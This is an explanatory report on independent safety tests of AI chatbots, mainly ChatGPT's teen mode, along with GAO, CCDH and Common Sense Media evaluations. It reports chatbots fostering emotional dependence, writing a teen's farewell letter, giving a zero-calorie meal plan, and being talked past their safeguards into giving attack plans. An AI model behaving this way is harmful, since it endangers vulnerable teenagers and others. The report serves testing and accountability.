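Continuous checks can reveal unannounced changes. Suppose a program sends the live assistant 50 crisis messages a day and raises an alarm if the assistant misses five or more. At a normal miss rate of 2 per cent, there would be about one false alarm a year. If a filter broke and the miss rate jumped to 12 per cent, the alarm would have a 73 per cent chance of going off on the first day and a 93 per cent chance within two days. If the miss rate rose only from 2 to 4 per cent, the alarm would take about three weeks on average to go off.

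Large companies can miss such faults for months. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its screening for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A daily check might have caught it within days, but only if it had included the kind of message that was getting through.

Daily checks can't replace an audit, because they test only for faults that someone has already thought of. They would not reveal that staff had stopped reading customers' complaints, or that teenagers had begun asking the assistant about diet pills. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest matching each check to how fast its subject changes. They propose automatic checks on the product's behaviour, a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident, and a deep audit at longer intervals for things that change slowly,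 such as management. For the pharmacy, an alarm should suspend the affected part of the grade until a person has read the failed replies.

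## What outside tests of AI products have found

An outside test adds something if it reveals a fact about a product that the maker left out or got wrong. To judge whether a reported fault does this, readers need to know what the maker had said on the same point and whether the fault lies in the product or in the test.

Outside testers have found failures that makers had not disclosed, and they have confirmed some of the makers' claims. They have been less successful at comparing products. Some evidence suggests that makers fix the failures testers find, but most of it comes from the makers themselves.

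### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of standing instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI promised stronger protections, more alerts to parents, and reminders steering pupils towards a tutoring feature called Study mode. It also said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

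The Youth AI Safety Institute could check these promises against its own earlier results, because it had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August. It sent the same prompts to accounts with the new mode between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds totalled more than 4,000 prompts.

Some protections worked. In both rounds, ChatGPT refused every prompt that asked for romantic or sexual role play. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The hotlines it named were current. When pupils chose to use study mode, it usually guided them through the problem.

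Testing showed that other promises were not kept. With Study mode off, the new homework reminder appeared in 91 per cent of 80 runs, but ChatGPT did the assignment in every run. Before the launch, it had done the assignment about 80 per cent of the time. Replies to 168 prompts about friendship and growing up were mostly the same as before. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour ("Probably deep blue"), and it told a teenager whose friends were worried about the teenager's heavy use of it, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

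The Youth AI Safety Institute published some of its questions about ChatGPT for Teens before testing it. One question, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, was where OpenAI draws the line between a personal chatbot and one that pretends to be a person, since teenagers can make ChatGPT's tone warmer. Publishing questions first makes it harder for a tester to go looking for whatever makes the best headline. But the institute did not test the tone settings in its October assessment, so the assessment only partly answers that question.

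### Missed crisis referrals

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to outside help. Testers using accounts registered to 13-year-olds recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to each.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
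| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26 per cent of the referrals. This figure is based on 201 prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts is probably between 20 and 33 per cent. ChatGPT fell below 95 per cent on three red lines: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs reflecting an impaired sense of reality.

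Crisis referral was below the threshold before the launch too, so the new mode did not create the problem. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent could easily be due to chance. The ten-point fall in the share of replies with a hotline is less likely to be due to chance, which would produce a change that large only about one time in 40 if the prompts were independent. The change also varied widely by topic. The share fell from 63 to 3 per cent on prompts about depression but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on prompts about drug use.

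The institute counted a "missed referral" even when ChatGPT recognised the danger and urged a girl to tell her mother at once, if it named no hotline, professional or medical service. If the institute had accepted a trusted adult as enough, ChatGPT would have passed at least 94 per cent of the prompts overall, and 201 prompts are too few to distinguish that from 95 per cent. The stricter rule is still defensible, because one of the fictional teenagers in the tests lives with an abusive father and "tell your dad" is bad advice for her.

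The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new mode may not have caused the differences. Sending the same prompts to adult accounts in both periods would have helped to separate the effects of the mode from those of a model change. A parent deciding in October whether to allow ChatGPT didn't need to know the cause, but an engineer would need to know it to fix the product.

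In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, Ina Fried of Axios (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. This doesn't contradict the institute's finding, because a chatbot can show more hotlines in total while showing fewer to the people who need them. Suppose teenagers have a million conversations, of which 10,000 involve a crisis. If the share of crisis conversations that get a hotline falls from 33 to 23 per cent, while the share of other conversations that get one rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the total rises from 13,200 to 22,100.

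There is some evidence of such misplaced referrals. The psychiatrists judged that none of the institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing, for each hazard, the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT showed a hotline before and after the launch.

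### Parental alerts

A parent who links an account to a teenager's is supposed to get an alert when the teenager's conversation turns dangerous. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute's testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as teenagers in crisis in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The testers explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

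The institute did get alerts on accounts it had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. That account had sent 251 prompts that called for a referral, but the alerts did not repeat as the conversations went on. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

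OpenAI's best objection is that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified. The lack of alerts from those accounts is therefore not evidence of how ChatGPT judges a crisis.

It had linked other accounts for longer, but doesn't give the number. If there were six, and each counts as an independent test, the lack of an alert from any of them would mean that alerts reach parents in at most about 39 per cent of such conversations. Even 39 per cent would be poor for a feature meant for emergencies.

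The objection weakens the institute's theory about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but the institute had also linked them for longer, and at least some were paid, while the accounts that produced none were free. In a better test, testers would link several accounts, wait a week, talk only about homework, and then disclose a crisis once.

OpenAI updated its help page to mention the three-hour delay only after it had reviewed the institute's draft. Before then, a parent who linked an account at six in the evening would have had no reason to expect the protections to be delayed until nine.

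### Age estimates and Study Hours

ChatGPT is supposed to detect when someone who registered as an adult is really a child. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and talked about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen mode.

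Seven days of testing showed that a 13-year-old who lies about her age can use the adult version for a week. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, so the test can't show that the system never works. OpenAI says it adds some protections while it decides, though weaker ones than in the teen mode, but the institute saw no change.

Study Hours let a parent choose when new chats start in Study mode. The institute found that a pupil could leave Study mode by deleting "@study" from the message box. OpenAI replied that it had deliberately made the feature flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* describes Study mode as a default for new chats, not a lock. The two sides agree on what the product does but disagree about what parents should expect, and more tests won't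 resolve that disagreement.

### "Safety Not Found"

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, published *Safety Not Found*, a second outside test of ChatGPT's teen accounts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) calls the CCDH the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The report classed 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children as harmful, rising to 82 per cent when simple techniques were used to get round the safeguards. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

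The institute and CCDH agree about alerts. CCDH found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the alerts also varied across the four countries in the study. Because the two teams used different methods, a mistake by one of them is less likely to explain their shared conclusion. But if CCDH also tested newly linked accounts, the same delay could have affected its results.

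The institute and CCDH seem to disagree about harmful content. The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not give dangerous instructions, whereas CCDH obtained a lot of harmful material, including a meal plan with no calories for an account registered to a 13-year-old. Disguised prompts may account for much of the 82 per cent, but not for the 41 per cent.

The institute's 26 per cent and CCDH's 41 per cent can't be compared directly because they measure different failures. If a reply declines to discuss dieting but names no source of help, the institute counts it as a failure, while CCDH may rate it harmless. CCDH rates a reply harmful if it supplies a dangerous diet and then recommends a doctor, but that reply passes the institute's referral test. The two teams also chose different prompts, and the institute tested only from accounts based in the San Francisco area. The simplest way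 to explain the gap would be for each team to score a sample of the other's transcripts.

What the 82 per cent figure means also depends on how CCDH counted attempts. If it disguised only the prompts that ChatGPT had at first handled safely, and counted a success on either try, the disguises worked on about 69 per cent of those prompts (41 of the 59 in every 100). If it disguised all the prompts and counted only the new replies, the disguises worked 82 per cent of the time.

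In an earlier report, *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) found that 53 per cent of 1,200 responses were harmful. CCDH collected those responses through the developer interface, not the app, so the drop to 41 per cent may not mean that ChatGPT became safer.

### A covert test by the US government

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their makers. *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO released in November, reports that investigators got information from all four chatbots that could help someone plan a serious attack. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

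All four products resisted at first, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these defences with common techniques, and each product produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots assembled it in hours when this might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

GAO tested each product once. A single success is consistent with any success rate from about 5 per cent upwards, so the result shows that a determined person can succeed but not how often. The results also can't be used to rank the products, because GAO gave them different tasks and did not reveal which product gave which plan. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected to comparing the models. Withholding the names deprives buyers of information,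 but a ranking based on one test per product would have been worse than no ranking.

One company's reply is another example of how results depend on whether prompts or goals are counted. The company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something safer. The product looks well defended when prompts are counted, even though the attacker achieved the goal. The company's three categories also cover nearly all the prompts, so either a few harmful answers were lost in rounding or the company judged as harmless some answers that GAO found useful.

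None of the four makers claimed that its safeguards were perfect. Anthropic said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes that an attacker can defeat any single one. GAO demonstrated that an outsider could get through all the layers in one working day, using techniques that were already common.

### Confirmed claims and outsiders' mistakes

Good results from outside tests are useful too, as they were for the hospitals that use Epic's second sepsis tool. Lyonne Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, a study for the Family Online Safety Institute, used a simulated teen account and reported that some safeguards worked as intended. It also found gaps, including delays before settings took effect. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, the test dates from November 2025 and can't establish how the newer teen mode performs.

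When a test confirms a claim about a product, the result holds only for the kind of user the tester imitated. For example, ChatGPT passed the institute's direct tests of romantic role play, but when a tester posing as a teenager asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as though it were the teenager's partner. A parent who read only that the chatbot refuses romantic role play would think it safer than it is.

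Outsiders also make mistakes, or describe a correct figure badly, as the FTC did with Workado's detector. The election test that NPR reported may have accessed Claude without some of the app's safeguards. Similarly, the institute tested parental alerts on some accounts that may not have finished linking.

The institute handled the problem fairly well. It had shown OpenAI a draft, made factual corrections, and printed a note about the three-hour delay. But it stood by its conclusion without saying how many accounts the delay affected, which readers would need to know to judge the dispute. It also did not calculate how often its testers agreed with one another. Agreement matters more when testers judge whether a reply sounded like a friend than when they check whether it named a hotline.

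### Comparisons between products

An outsider can give several rival products the same test, which a maker has little reason to do if it expects its own product to do badly. In March 2026, CCDH and CNN published the results of such a test of ten chatbots, using accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks. Meta AI and Perplexity helped in nearly every exchange.

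The testers collected more than 700 responses, or about 70 per chatbot if they split them evenly. With that many, a chatbot's measured failure rate could be off by up to 12 percentage points by chance. That is precise enough to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that rarely does, but not to rank the ones in the middle.

When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures like those it made to ChatGPT led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The calls show that fast alerts are technically possible, though ChatGPT's maker may not be able to copy the method because ChatGPT has far more users. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps with licensed professionals were safer, while AI therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots. It rated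 Wysa, a popular therapy app, Unacceptable. Parents would have had little reason to expect that rating for an app built for mental health care.

Ratings from a single evaluator are easier to compare than figures from several, but only if its tests stay the same. Common Sense Media has rated the risk of Gemini's version with teen protections High and that of Meta AI Unacceptable. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reported that ChatGPT's rating was "moderate" in August 2025. The rating rose to High that October and Unacceptable a year later. Common Sense Media says that both ChatGPT and its own tests changed between the last two ratings. A rival rated under the older tests may therefore look safer than ChatGPT only because it hasn't been retested.

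The newest comparison of AI agents covers models rather than finished products. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that an independent tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open models doing worst. Open models come without the filters that companies run on their own servers. Those filters may explain part of the gap if the tracker tested the other models with them on.

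### Whether makers repair what outsiders find

The most direct evidence that outside tests lead to fixes comes from tests in which the maker cooperated. teiss' *What we know about US stress tests* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found simple tricks that got round Anthropic's safeguards, and that Anthropic said it had patched the weaknesses. Anthropic had given the testers access to its models and documentation on its safety mechanisms. The testers could therefore describe specific weaknesses to people who could fix them, whereas a published failure rate shows only that something is wrong.

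After GAO's covert test, all four makers said their products had improved since the spring. That is probably true, since they all update their products often. But they might have made the same changes without the test, and a general improvement might not stop the attacks GAO used.

OpenAI's response to outside tests has been mixed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Fake friend* in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. That October, Common Sense Media also credited OpenAI with better detection of mental-health crises. Outside tests may have hastened these changes, but so may the death of Adam Raine and the public anger that followed, and the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. A smaller CCDH test, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, found that OpenAI almost never replied when harmful answers were reported through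 its official channel, though it could have acted on the reports without replying.

Makers may also concentrate on the hazards that get the most publicity. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that companies had worked on suicide prevention, but the chatbots still failed on conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. ChatGPT showed a similar pattern in September 2026, when it named a hotline in 77 per cent of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for a referral, but in only 3 per cent of those about depression. Some of this difference is reasonable because a suicidal teenager usually needs a hotline more urgently, but the fall from 63 to 3 per cent on depression is harder to defend.

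Courts may add to the pressure. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents, and CCDH says its 2025 research is helping the state's case. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that outside testers can't see, although this may take years.

Testing again shows whether a repair worked. The institute already has two sets of results on the same 390 mental-health prompts, so it could run those prompts a third time after OpenAI's next update, along with a few hundred new ones that OpenAI has not seen.
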